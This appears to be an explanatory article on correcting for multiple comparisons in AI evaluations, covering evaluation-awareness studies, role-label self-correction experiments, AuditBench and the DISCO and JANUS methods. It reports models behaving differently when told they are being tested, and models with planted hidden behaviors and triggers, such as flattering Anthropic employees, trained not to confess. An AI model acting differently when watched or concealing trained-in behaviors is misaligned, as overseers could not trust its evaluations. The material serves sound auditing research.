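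Two larger studies tested related contexts. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) asked models for code for eight critical sectors, including energy, defense and nuclear power. None of the eight differed significantly from a neutral prompt, even before correction. Across all eight, automated tools flagged 11.4% of programs, compared with 14.0% for neutral prompts. Two placebo sectors, online shopping and online education, had a rate of 10.5%, so the lower rate for critical sectors isn't evidence that models take extra care with critical systems. An ordinary place name would have worked as a placebo in CrowdStrike's experiment. *SecDrift* isn't strong evidence about R1, which returned code for only 43% of prompts. For any one sector, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 9 percentage points or more.

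Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, described the user's nationality, gender and experience to two other models and collected more than 35,000 programs. They found no systematic pattern in the programs' security. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 3.4 to 5.7% more problems with each of the 18 descriptions than with none. When every description beats the baseline, the gain probably comes from having any description at all, or from a baseline that was low by chance, rather than from a particular nationality.

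Because R1's weights are public, anyone can run a better replication. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 80% power takes about 410 answers per context, and detecting half that rise takes about 1,550. The replication would be better if it spread those answers over several hundred tasks instead of repeating the same 50, and if it included a few ordinary places alongside Tibet.

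## Test cues and role labels: which comparisons to correct for

On the more favorable assumption, CrowdStrike's Tibet result has a p-value of 0.002. That would pass a Bonferroni correction for the eight political and geographical phrases but not for all 120 configurations, so whether it counts as a finding depends on which family of comparisons is used. Three experiments published in 2026 used different families, and their results show how much the choice matters.

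### A test notice in six languages

Some models behave more cautiously when they can tell that a conversation is a test, but most research on this is in English. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) asked whether this also happens in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada.

Four open models received 199 harmful and 200 benign requests in each of these languages and in English, with each of five notes placed in front in turn. The plain note was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." One note added that the company was logging responses to improve its product, and another that an AI safety team would review them. The other two announced a safety test, one in ordinary sentences and one as a configuration tag. Each model answered every version once at temperature 0, which gave 47,880 responses. Another model, which couldn't see the notes, judged whether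 each response was a refusal.

Compared with the plain note, the explicit test notice raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average and refusals of benign ones by 3.9. The safety-review note raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points compared with the product-logging note. The explicit notice also said that unsafe responses would count as failures, so some of its effect may come from telling the model what the testers wanted.

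### The McNemar test on one model

Garg and colleagues tested each of the 24 combinations of model and language separately, using the McNemar test, as in *The Date You Didn't Set*. These are the counts for Sarvam-M, an Indian model, on harmful requests in English:

| | Refused with the plain note | Did not refuse with the plain note |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with the test notice | 160 | 18 |
| Did not refuse with the test notice | 4 | 17 |

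The test ignores the 160 requests that the model refused both times and the 17 that it refused neither time. That leaves 22 requests where the result changed, and the p-value is the probability that 22 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 4:

p = 2 × (1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 2²² = 0.0043

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 heads, and the factor of 2 covers splits in the other direction. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 178 refusals with 164 would give a p-value of about 0.04, ten times larger.

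### Three families of 24 or one of 72

Garg and colleagues applied Holm's rule separately to three families of 24 McNemar tests. They published the counts behind every test, so anyone can redo the correction with different families. The table shows how many of the 24 results in each row are significant.

| Comparison | No correction | Holm, separate families | Holm, one family of 72 | Benjamini-Hochberg, separate | Benjamini-Hochberg, one family |
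|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test notice, harmful requests | 23 | 23 | 21 | 23 | 23 |
| Test notice, benign requests | 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Safety review against product logging, harmful requests | 11 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

With Holm's rule, pooling removes four findings, including the Sarvam-M result above. That result has the second-largest p-value of the 24 in its own family, so it only has to fall below 0.05/2, or 0.025. In the pooled family it ranks 31st, where the limit would be 0.05/42, or about 0.0012.

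The conclusion about harmful requests hardly depends on which comparisons are corrected for. Garg and colleagues ran 230 significance tests in 19 families. Even a Bonferroni correction for all 230 would leave 19 of the 24 harmful-request results significant, though it would leave only one in each of the other two rows.

Under Benjamini-Hochberg, pooling adds findings instead of removing them. The rule allows a fixed share of false findings, so the many strong results for harmful requests loosen the significance threshold for weaker results elsewhere. The FDR of 5% applies to the combined list of 39 findings, but the share of false findings among the seven for benign requests could be much higher. A researcher could exploit this by adding comparisons she knows will succeed.

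For the safety-review note, testing the 24 combinations one by one obscures the main result. Only four pass Holm's rule, but refusals rose in all 24, and the 95% confidence interval for the average rise is 3.6 to 5.7 points. A single test of the average would show a clear effect and need no correction. The 24 separate tests are needed only to identify which models and languages show the effect.

### The same error under another label

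Models often fail to point out mistakes in their own reasoning, even when they can catch the same mistakes elsewhere. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied whether this depends on the role label, the part of the chat format that marks text as coming from, for example, the user or a tool. They used one large family of comparisons for their main results.

They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In four other versions, they also repeated the statement word for word, labeled as a user message, a user message starting with "Wait," a calculator result, or a block of stored memory. A judge model recorded whether the response explicitly rejected the false statement.

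The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In every problem, the model had let the error pass when not asked to check, so the results describe only those cases. On math problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it also appeared as a stored memory.

Comparing four labels with the baseline in each of 12 combinations gives 48 contrasts. Before correction, 31 were significant, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. After Holm's correction across all 48, 28 remained significant. The number of combinations with at least one significant effect fell from 10 to 9, because the only significant effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a gain of 23 points, was no longer significant. A smaller family of contrasts would probably not have changed this, since the effect's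 p-value was between 0.01 and 0.05 and the threshold in a family of four would have been 0.0125.

How Chen and colleagues calculated their p-values matters about as much as the correction. They drew 10,000 resamples of the 30 problems and checked how often the gain disappeared. On logic puzzles, the calculator label led Llama-3.3-70B to reject the error in 8 of 30 cases, compared with none at baseline. They report a p-value below 0.001, because a resample almost always includes at least one of those eight cases. The exact McNemar test gives 0.0078, the probability that eight coin tosses all land the same way. The exact test's figure is safer, since resampling can't produce changes in the other direction when the original sample has none.

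With the exact test, a net gain of d problems can't have a p-value below 2^(1 − d). Given this limit, at most 25 contrasts and 8 combinations among the 48 gains could pass Holm's rule. The correction removed three contrasts, and changing the test would remove at least three more. Most of the large effects would still be significant after both changes.

### Academic questions and business advice

In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) compared two ways of asking about the effects of AI in companies. An academic prompt might say that consultants wrote reports 40% faster after adopting AI and ask whether this shows that AI improves efficiency. The practical prompts asked for advice, such as how to present a plan to management. Four commercial models answered each of six scenarios ten times under each framing, giving 480 responses. A response counted as cautious if it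 named a specific problem with inferring cause and effect, such as another change at the firm.

Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of responses to the academic prompts were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% for the practical ones. All four p-values were under 10⁻²², far below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0125 for four models. In a second experiment, Okumura followed each practical answer with a request to reconsider it "from the perspective of causal relationships". The share of cautious responses rose to between 73.3% and 100%, and McNemar tests were again significant for all four models.

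Okumura also compared the models with one another in six pairwise tests, which he called exploratory and did not correct. Exploratory tests can only suggest something to check later, unlike confirmatory tests, which check a hypothesis with an analysis chosen before seeing the data. Leaving these tests uncorrected produced no spurious findings, since the smallest p-value was 0.095. A correction would also have made it easier to satisfy Okumura's prediction that the models would not differ, because it makes nonsignificant results more likely.

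Pooling all 15 tests in the paper into one family wouldn't change any conclusion, but counting scenarios instead of responses would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was cautious in all ten practical answers for one scenario and in none for the other five. If the six scenarios are the sample, five changed in one direction and none in the other, which gives a McNemar p-value of 0.06 instead of 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Even six changes out of six would give 0.03, which is above the corrected limit. The drop is real for these prompts, but six scenarios are too few to establish much about practical questions in general.

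The prompts also differed in content, not just framing. Five of the six practical prompts left out the statistics, so the model had no data to be cautious about. "Where should we start?" is a request for a plan. The one practical prompt that included a statistic was also the only one that regularly got cautious answers. Okumura's alternative explanation is that this prompt was a question about how to judge the matter, while the others were written as if the decision to go ahead had been made. He sorted the prompts this way after seeing the results, and his most striking figure, one cautious response out of 200, depends on leaving this scenario out. He labels that analysis exploratory too.

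### Comparisons outside every family

A correction covers only the tests that researchers put into it, and some choices that affect a result never become tests at all.

The scoring rule is one of these choices. Chen and colleagues counted explicit rejections of the error. When they rescored two models' math answers by whether the final answer was right, none of the eight contrasts was significant. The memory label, which had produced the most rejections from Llama-3.3-70B, now had the lowest score, 56.7% against 70% at baseline. They chose the stricter rule because they were studying whether models point out errors, and they report the results of both. A researcher who reported only the rule that gave the better result would have had two chances of a finding, and Holm's correction for 48 contrasts would not have accounted for the second.

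Garg and colleagues had a second model judge 7,200 of their responses. The effect of the explicit test notice was 16.2 points with the first judge and 13.7 with the second, both clearly above zero. The product-logging note had a significant effect on refusals of harmful requests with the first judge (2.9 points) but not with the second (0.7 points).

The size of the effect also depends on the wording. Chen and colleagues tried five versions of the instruction to check the reasoning, using one model and the memory label. The gains ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points and averaged 31. The largest came from the wording they used for their main results. They may have chosen that wording first, but picking it from the five for its result would have inflated the effect, just as picking a trading rule for its past returns does.

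Researchers may also drop a model. One version of Chen and colleagues' appendix counts 13 combinations and 52 contrasts, including those for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the main results omit and for which no effect survived correction. The omission barely matters here, since 28 contrasts survive either way, but it raises the share of combinations with an effect from 9 of 13 to 9 of 12. Pilot prompts that researchers abandoned before the main experiment are harder to assess, and none of the three papers gives a count of them.

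Researchers sometimes draw conclusions from comparisons they didn't test. Garg and colleagues conclude that the rise in refusals is at least as large in Indic languages as in English, based on average rises of 14.4 and 10.6 points respectively, but none of their 230 tests compares the two rises.

### Small families and large ones

The argument for small families is that separate questions should be corrected separately. Whether a test notice makes a model refuse benign requests has no bearing on whether it makes the model refuse harmful ones. Yet pooling the three comparisons under Holm's rule removes two of Garg and colleagues' 23 findings on harmful requests. If every extra check weakened the main result, researchers would have a reason to run fewer checks, or to publish them in separate papers where nobody would pool them. Small families also preserve statistical power, which matters when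 missing a real trigger would have serious consequences.

The case for large families is that readers remember the most striking result, whichever family it came from. If 19 independent families each have a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding overall is 62%. Researchers can also weaken the correction by dividing a family into smaller ones, and a family of one test gets no correction. If they choose the division after seeing the p-values, that choice is another forking path.

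The best guide is probably the claim that the researcher wants to make. Suppose she has tested a notice on 24 combinations of model and language:

- **"It has an effect in at least one combination."** Any of the 24 tests could produce this claim by luck, so all 24 belong in the family.
- **"It has an effect on average."** One test of the average is enough.
- **"It has an effect in every combination."** This needs no correction, because all 24 tests have to pass at 0.05 and luck in one of them can't establish the claim. Garg and colleagues' data narrowly fail this standard, since Gemma-3 in Telugu has a p-value of 0.27.

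An evaluator searching for unknown triggers would report a hit in any context, so her family of comparisons is every context she tried, including those she considered pilots. If she then retests a shortlist on new data, the family for the retest is only the shortlist.

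## DISCO: limiting false findings while an AI agent searches

Unlike an evaluator with a fixed list of contexts, an AI agent that searches another model for odd behavior usually starts without a set number of tests, because it picks each test based on earlier results. It may try eight ideas or thirty before its budget runs out. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from November, measures how often such agents report false findings and proposes DISCO, a method that limits the false discovery rate while leaving the agent largely free to choose what to test.

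### Patterns and examples

Madras and colleagues define behavior discovery as the search for patterns in a model's behavior. The claim that harmful requests written as poems usually get past a model's safety training describes a pattern, rather than a single successful prompt, because it predicts what will happen with poems nobody has tried. Any claim about a trigger describes a pattern in this sense.

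The search has a target model, a query budget, and a set of hypotheses it could test. Each hypothesis has a null version, such as "the model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time". One long summary is no reason to reject this null, since up to one in five can be long under it. The search ends with a list of rejected nulls.

### AuditBench and its investigator agent

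The most elaborate search method that Madras and colleagues tested comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a set of 56 language models with planted behaviors for comparing tools that find such behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors, including flattery, made-up citations, and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behavior into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, then used two kinds of further training to keep the models from confessing, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Some of the behaviors have triggers. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

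The investigator agent is a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that chats with the target and keeps a research log. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. A third model compares the guesses with the planted behavior, and the run counts as a success if any guess matches. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates many text fragments for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

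This scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so an agent that names the planted behavior and nine imaginary ones scores as well as one that names only the planted behavior. The agent is also told that a planted behavior exists and that it should keep candidates it is less sure of. This setup makes sense for comparing tools, because the researchers know which behavior was planted. Someone evaluating a new model doesn't know the answer, so she would have ten guesses and no way to tell which were right.

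The success rate can't be converted into a false discovery rate either. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks Llama already had, so a guess that doesn't match the planted behavior may still be true.

### How often the findings were false

Madras and colleagues ran five search methods without any statistical tests:

- **Self-report:** ask the target to describe its own behavior.
- **Uniform probing:** spread the queries evenly over a fixed list of categories.
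- **Repeated-sample probing:** use fewer categories and collect several answers to each query.
- **Adaptive red teaming:** write small batches of unusual prompts, each batch based on the answers to the previous one.
- **Investigator agent:** keep a log of every answer and use it to choose both the next queries and the final hypotheses.

Each method ran on five tasks, with 400 to 900 queries per search. In Word Count, the agent looked for dishes whose recipes are shorter in English than in French. In Hedging, it looked for contested topics on which the target answers without words such as "may". In the other three tasks, which involved image models, it looked for scenes with unusually many orange cats, activities with unusually many right-handed people, and half-drawn patterns that the target could or couldn't complete by mirroring them.

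Nobody has a list of the true patterns in these models, so Madras and colleagues checked each finding by trying to replicate it. A fresh agent, told to try to disprove the finding, wrote 100 new queries and ran a statistical test on the answers. A false finding has a p-value above 0.5 half the time, so they estimated the number of false findings by doubling the number of p-values above 0.5. If three of eight findings have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is six false findings, or 75%.

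| Search method | False discovery rate, text tasks | False discovery rate, image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Uniform probing | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Averaged over all tasks, every method had a false discovery rate of about 0.4 or higher. On Word Count, the rate varied widely depending on which model ran the search. Adaptive red teaming had a rate of 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the investigator agent had a lower rate with Gemini (0.19) than with Claude (0.45). An evaluator therefore can't assume that a method with a low rate under one model will be reliable under another.

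Some false claims sound reasonable. According to one self-report, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 fails more than 10% of the time when mirroring dense patterns or patterns on a colored background. But it succeeded in 99 of 100 new attempts.

The length of the list probably contributes to these rates. Four of the five methods reported exactly 7.5 findings on average in every text experiment, which suggests that they reported as many as they were allowed. A shorter list of the agent's best guesses might have contained a smaller share of false findings.

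Letting the agent run its own tests isn't enough to prevent false findings. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gave AI agents data with no real relationship. Most of the confident "yes" answers came from agents that had misread a high p-value as strong evidence, or had tried several models and relied on the most significant result. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), uncorrected agents reported p below 0.05 in nearly every analysis, even though the null hypothesis was true.

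### From p-values to e-values

DISCO measures evidence with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. It can be thought of as the payout from a $1 bet against the null, at odds that are fair or worse for the gambler if the null is true. If the bet pays $50, either the null is false or she was very lucky. Her chance of getting $50 or more under a true null is at most 1 in 50, because otherwise her expected payout would exceed her $1 stake.

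Madras and colleagues turn each p-value into an e-value with the formula

E = κp^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses in advance. Under a true null, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of κp^(κ−1) over that range is exactly 1. A smaller κ is a bolder bet, since it pays more for very small p-values and loses more on ordinary ones.

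| p-value | E with κ = 0.5 | E with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 317 |

Converting p-values to e-values discards much of the evidence. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 becomes an e-value of 16, and the general guarantee is only that a true null produces an e-value that high with probability at most 1 in 16.

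In return, the evaluator can keep adding data. If she tests a hypothesis on several fresh batches of queries, she can multiply the e-values, and the running product is also an e-value. With κ = 0.5, p-values of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 become e-values of 2.2, 3.5 and 5.0, and their product is about 40. In terms of the bet, she puts all her winnings from one batch on the next.

She may look at the product after every batch and stop whenever she likes. If the null is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she continues. Ordinary p-values don't offer this guarantee. Even when the null is true, someone who keeps adding data until p falls below 0.05 will reach that threshold far more than 5% of the time.

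Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, point out a related advantage of e-values when several teams study the same question. An e-value of 3 from the first team is weak evidence, but a second team can multiply it by its own e-value, whereas people tend to discard a p-value of 0.1 or try to improve it by p-hacking.

### The eBH rule

Wang and Ramdas also adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to e-values. Their rule, eBH, needs a target false discovery rate α and, in the version that Madras and colleagues use, a declared limit on the number of hypotheses:

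1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest and number them by rank.
2. Give each rank a threshold of limit / (α × rank).
3. Find the lowest-placed e-value that reaches its threshold.
4. Accept that hypothesis and every hypothesis placed above it.

Suppose the target is 0.1 and the four largest e-values are 250, 120, 70 and 30.

| Rank | E-value | Threshold with a limit of 20 | Threshold with a limit of 50 |
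|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 200 | 500 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 250 |
| 3 | 70 | 67 | 167 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 125 |

From the same evidence, the evaluator accepts three hypotheses if she declared a limit of 20, but none if she declared a limit of 50.

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives a version of the short proof that eBH works. If the rule accepts k hypotheses, each has an e-value E of at least limit / (α × k), so 1/k is at most α × E / limit. Each accepted hypothesis whose null is true adds 1/k to the false share of the list. Since E averages at most 1 under a true null, each true null adds at most α / limit to the expected false share. The number of true nulls can't exceed the limit, so the expected false share is at most α.

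This argument holds even when the tests are dependent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. This matters for AI-driven searches, where one hypothesis is often a variation on another. By contrast, *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes that under the worst kinds of dependence, the false discovery rate of Benjamini-Hochberg can exceed its target by a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of tests.

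Using eBH reduces statistical power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that eBH's false discovery rate is often far below its target, so it misses many true findings it could have accepted while staying within that target. According to Wang and Ramdas, eBH is typically no more powerful than Benjamini-Hochberg when the e-values are just converted p-values. DISCO's e-values are converted p-values, so the reason to use them is that they allow adaptive search. To recover some power, Madras and colleagues multiply each e-value by a factor calculated from its known distribution under the null.

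### Adding eBH to the five search methods

The simplest way to use eBH is to let the agent search without restrictions and then test the candidates it shortlists. Madras and colleagues used half of the budget for the search and half for new queries to test the shortlist. The correction then has to cover only the shortlisted candidates.

On the text tasks, this reduced the average false discovery rate of every method to 0.02 or less, against a target of 0.1. On the image tasks, the averages ranged from 0.07 to 0.19, and four of the five methods exceeded the target in the handedness task. Self-report had the highest rate there, at 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.42). Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too poorly specified to verify. If a claim is ambiguous, the agent that discovers it and the agent that checks it may test different things, and no correction can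 prevent that.

Adding eBH also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. A finding counted as true if its replication had a p-value of 0.05 or less. Part of the loss must come from halving the search budget and part from the strict thresholds, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### How DISCO avoids a fixed limit

An agent with 900 queries, in batches of 30, could test up to 30 hypotheses. It might test only 12 if it keeps returning to promising ones. Under ordinary eBH, the evaluator has to declare the limit of 30 in advance, which makes every threshold two and a half times as high as a limit of 12 would.

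She can't insert the number of hypotheses after the search, because that number may depend on luck. Suppose the first hypothesis is false but reaches an e-value of 12. An agent that stops there has tested one hypothesis, so the threshold is 10 and the false finding passes. If the e-value had been low, the agent would have tested more hypotheses and the threshold would have risen. The count is therefore smallest when a false hypothesis looks best, so the proof of eBH no longer holds.

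DISCO breaks this link by restricting what the agent can see and how long it can pursue one idea. In the experiments, each round went as follows:

1. The agent chooses a hypothesis from earlier rounds or proposes a new one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, the agent fixes the statistical test and the null value before anyone writes a query.
3. A separate model call writes a batch of new queries, and the target answers them.
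4. The test produces a p-value, which the software converts to an e-value and multiplies into the running product for that hypothesis.
5. The hypothesis is frozen, meaning that the agent can't test it again, if its product has reached 50 or it has had three rounds.

When the budget runs out, eBH runs with the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested. In the worked example, an agent that could have tested 50 hypotheses but tested only 20 would keep roughly the thresholds for 20 and accept three findings instead of none.

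In step 1, the agent doesn't see the target model's answers or the exact e-values. It sees only whether the evidence for each hypothesis is weak (below 0.99), moderate, or strong (50 or more), and hypotheses labeled weak are dropped. Its decisions can depend on these labels but not on whether a moderate e-value is 2 or 40. So once the labels are known, the exact e-value of a false hypothesis doesn't reveal how many others the agent tested. The researchers can use simulation to estimate the average of such e-values under the null, then adjust the target error rate to account for it.

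All of this depends on the software hiding the answers. The program clears the agent's conversation history every round, and the model call that writes the queries receives no earlier results. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes the same weak point. An AI that accidentally trains a model on its validation data will get p-values that no correction can repair. The paper's software makes it impossible to test a hypothesis without updating the record of errors allowed so far. It uses a different rule, LORD, to set the threshold for each new test according to earlier discoveries, and it includes a computer-checked proof that the rule controls the false discovery rate.

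### The guarantee and its assumptions

Before a search starts, Madras and colleagues can guarantee that

false discovery rate ≤ α × A + limit × P

Here A is the highest average e-value, for any permitted number of rounds, of a false hypothesis that has stayed below the freezing level. P is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches that level. The limit is still the largest number of hypotheses the agent could test. It no longer raises the thresholds directly, but it multiplies P, so P has to be tiny.

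For a target of 0.05 and a limit of 30, one of the paper's examples freezes hypotheses at 200 and uses κ = 0.5. This makes A about 1.00 and P about 0.00006, which gives a guarantee of 0.052. With bolder bets (κ = 0.2) and freezing at 50, P rises to 0.0026 and the guarantee weakens to 0.12, or 0.068 with a tighter calculation. The evaluator can still get a guarantee of 0.05 by running eBH at a stricter level, with some loss of power.

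A second guarantee applies after the search and takes its results into account. The experiments used this version, with a target of 0.1. It is conditional on no false hypothesis reaching an e-value of 50, which has a probability of about 97% on average. If every finding in the remaining 3% of searches were false, the overall rate of false findings could be as high as about 0.13, slightly above the 0.1 target.

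Besides the freezing and the bins, the proofs need two assumptions. First, the p-values of false hypotheses must follow a known distribution. A test on 20 yes-or-no answers can produce only a few different p-values, so Madras and colleagues add a random element that spreads them evenly between 0 and 1. Second, the target's answer must depend only on the current prompt, not on earlier queries or answers. That is reasonable for a fixed model on a private server. On a commercial service, a temporary fault like the ones Anthropic found in 2025 could affect several batches in a row, and an agent might then multiply evidence for a pattern caused by the fault.

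### Results

The fairest comparison is with a method that Madras and colleagues call BUW-eBH. It works in similar rounds, and its agent can see the answers and exact e-values, but the limit must be declared in advance. They also tested a simpler rule, type-I error control, which accepts any hypothesis as soon as its e-value passes 10. This limits the chance of accepting each false hypothesis to 10% but doesn't limit the false discovery rate.

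| Method | True discoveries, text | False discovery rate, text | True discoveries, image | False discovery rate, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.01 | 0.27 | 3.53 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.03 | 0.02 | 2.38 | 0.10 |
| BUW-eBH | 4.39 | 0.01 | 4.11 | 0.00 |
| Type-I error control | 7.86 | 0.01 | 5.92 | 0.01 |
| DISCO | 7.11 | 0.00 | 6.92 | 0.01 |

DISCO made 62% more true discoveries per search than BUW-eBH on the text tasks and 68% more on the image tasks, and the confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. The difference was smaller on the symmetry task, where DISCO averaged 1.05 true discoveries and BUW-eBH averaged 1.00. Each search there had room for only eight hypotheses, so DISCO could not gain much by avoiding a fixed limit.

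Tightening the target from 0.1 to 0.025 reduced DISCO's true discoveries only from 7.11 to 6.56 on text and from 6.92 to 6.65 on images, so many of the effects must have been large. One verified finding was that Google's image model draws orange cats more often when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one.

Hiding the answers from the agent didn't seem to hurt either. Madras and colleagues also ran a version of DISCO in which the agent sees everything, and their main results average the two. On text, the version with hidden answers made 8.94 true discoveries and the open version made 5.28. The two were nearly equal on images. The open version has a weaker guarantee because its agent sees more information. If one hypothesis finishes just below 50, the final thresholds can rise so far that almost nothing passes.

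Type-I error control is simpler than DISCO and had almost no false findings, which slightly weakens the case for DISCO. It probably did well because the agents proposed many true hypotheses. It can fail badly when true hypotheses are rare, and could let through as many as 19 false findings in the earlier search through 200 contexts.

Madras and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the real effects were known and sparse. Type-I error control exceeded the target false discovery rate, while DISCO and BUW-eBH stayed below it at all four targets from 0.01 to 0.2. DISCO also found more of the real effects than BUW-eBH, though all the methods missed most of them. Searching for a rare trigger is more like this simulation than the recipe task.

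### Counting discoveries

The count of true discoveries can include the same pattern more than once. On the handedness task, DISCO averaged 13.2 true discoveries from only 20 batches of queries. If an image model draws nearly everyone as right-handed, an agent can report the same bias for tennis, writing and cooking, and all three claims will replicate. The instructions discourage trivial variations, but the scoring still counts them.

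Such repetition also makes it easier for other hypotheses to pass, as strong results do under Benjamini-Hochberg. With 20 hypotheses and a target of 0.1, a hypothesis needs an e-value of 200 to pass alone, but only about 18 if ten versions of an obvious pattern have already passed.

A discovery can also be true without being important. In the recipe task, the null hypothesis was that the English version is shorter at most 10% of the time. A dish whose English version is shorter 25% of the time would count as a discovery, even though its French version is usually shorter.

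### What the experiments leave open

Replication by the same kind of agent can't show that a finding holds for other ways of writing prompts. The same models wrote the queries for the search and for the check, so both sets may share phrasing that produces the effect. Madras and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later work. An evaluator could test it by asking a different model, or a person, to write the 100 new queries.

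The lack of ground truth also means that nobody knows how many patterns the searches missed, so Madras and colleagues count true discoveries instead of calculating power. AuditBench could provide part of that ground truth, since each of its models has one known behavior. Madras and colleagues didn't run DISCO on those models, and none of their five tasks involved a planted trigger. Their instructions also told the agent what kind of pattern to look for, and an evaluator searching for an unknown trigger couldn't give such instructions.

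A trigger with a large effect would be easy to confirm once the agent had thought of it. The earlier example of a trigger that raises a behavior from 2% to 90% of runs had a p-value of about three in a billion. With κ = 0.5, this becomes an e-value of about 9,000, enough for a single finding under a declared limit of 900 hypotheses at a target of 0.1. With κ = 0.2, the limit could be above 100,000. Bonferroni's rule would allow ten million at the usual 0.05, so converting to an e-value lowers the limit greatly, but few searches would test enough hypotheses for this to matter. The loss would matter much more for weaker triggers.

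The guarantee requires new queries for every test. The proofs don't cover data snooping, or an agent that changes a hypothesis halfway through and keeps the evidence for the old version. Madras and colleagues list both as open problems. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) avoids data snooping by splitting the prompts in two. One model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first part and proposes a difference between two target models. Another model then scores how well each single answer from the second part fits the proposed difference, without being told which target produced it. Splitting also works for an evaluator who has a fixed set of transcripts and can't query the target again.

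## JANUS: checking error patterns against shuffled data and a holdout set

An evaluator who has only a fixed set of answers can still look for triggers in it. She can sort the prompts by some property, such as whether they mention a date, and compare the model's error rates with and without it. If she tries many properties, the largest difference may be luck. In June 2026 researchers introduced JANUS, a procedure for checking such patterns before anyone reports them. DISCO needs new queries and e-values, whereas JANUS works on answers that already exist:

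1. Write a fixed list of yes/no properties of the questions.
2. Split the questions at random into a discovery set and a holdout set (data kept out of the search and used only to check what it found).
3. On the discovery set, compare the error rates with and without each property.
4. Make decoys by shuffling the yes/no labels of each property across the questions. A decoy has as many yeses as the original, but only luck can relate it to the errors.
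5. Use the decoys to set a threshold, and keep the properties whose difference reaches it in either direction.
6. Confirm a pattern if the same group still has the higher error rate on the holdout set and the difference reaches a minimum chosen in advance.

### How decoys set the threshold

With L properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a threshold t is

estimated false share = (L / K) × (decoys at or above t) / (real properties at or above t)

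The factor L/K is needed because there are usually many more decoys than properties. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate within the target, which was 10% in the main experiments. Here is an invented example with 10 properties and 200 decoys, so L/K is 0.05.

| Threshold (points) | Real properties | Decoys | Expected false findings | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
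| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| 30 | 4 | 6 | 0.30 | 7.5% |
| 25 | 5 | 9 | 0.45 | 9% |
| 20 | 6 | 22 | 1.10 | 18% |

The threshold is 25 points, and five properties go on to the holdout check.

The idea comes partly from mass spectrometry, where software matches each measured spectrum to a peptide (a short piece of protein) in a database. *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* (2019) describes how researchers add a second database of decoys, which are shuffled or reversed peptides. A wrong match is equally likely to come from either database, so the number of decoy matches indicates how many matches to the original database are wrong.

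In that field, a rigorous guarantee requires adding 1 to the number of decoys before dividing. Otherwise, a search for the most generous threshold will favor thresholds where the decoy count is low by luck. Rajchert and Keich (2022) prove in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition* that for common targets such as 5% and 10%, adding less than 1 either changes nothing or can break the guarantee. The formula above has no added 1, and JANUS's developers say it has no formal guarantee for finite samples. They rely on the holdout check as the final safeguard.

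### Six patterns in a controlled test

The developers first tested JANUS on questions they had designed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. In the easy version, one table gave the code for each project. In the "long chain" version, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. In one such case, it stopped after the first step and returned the vendor's name. Four other switches made the question indirect, gave several people the same name, moved the answer toward the end of the tables, or removed the table layout.

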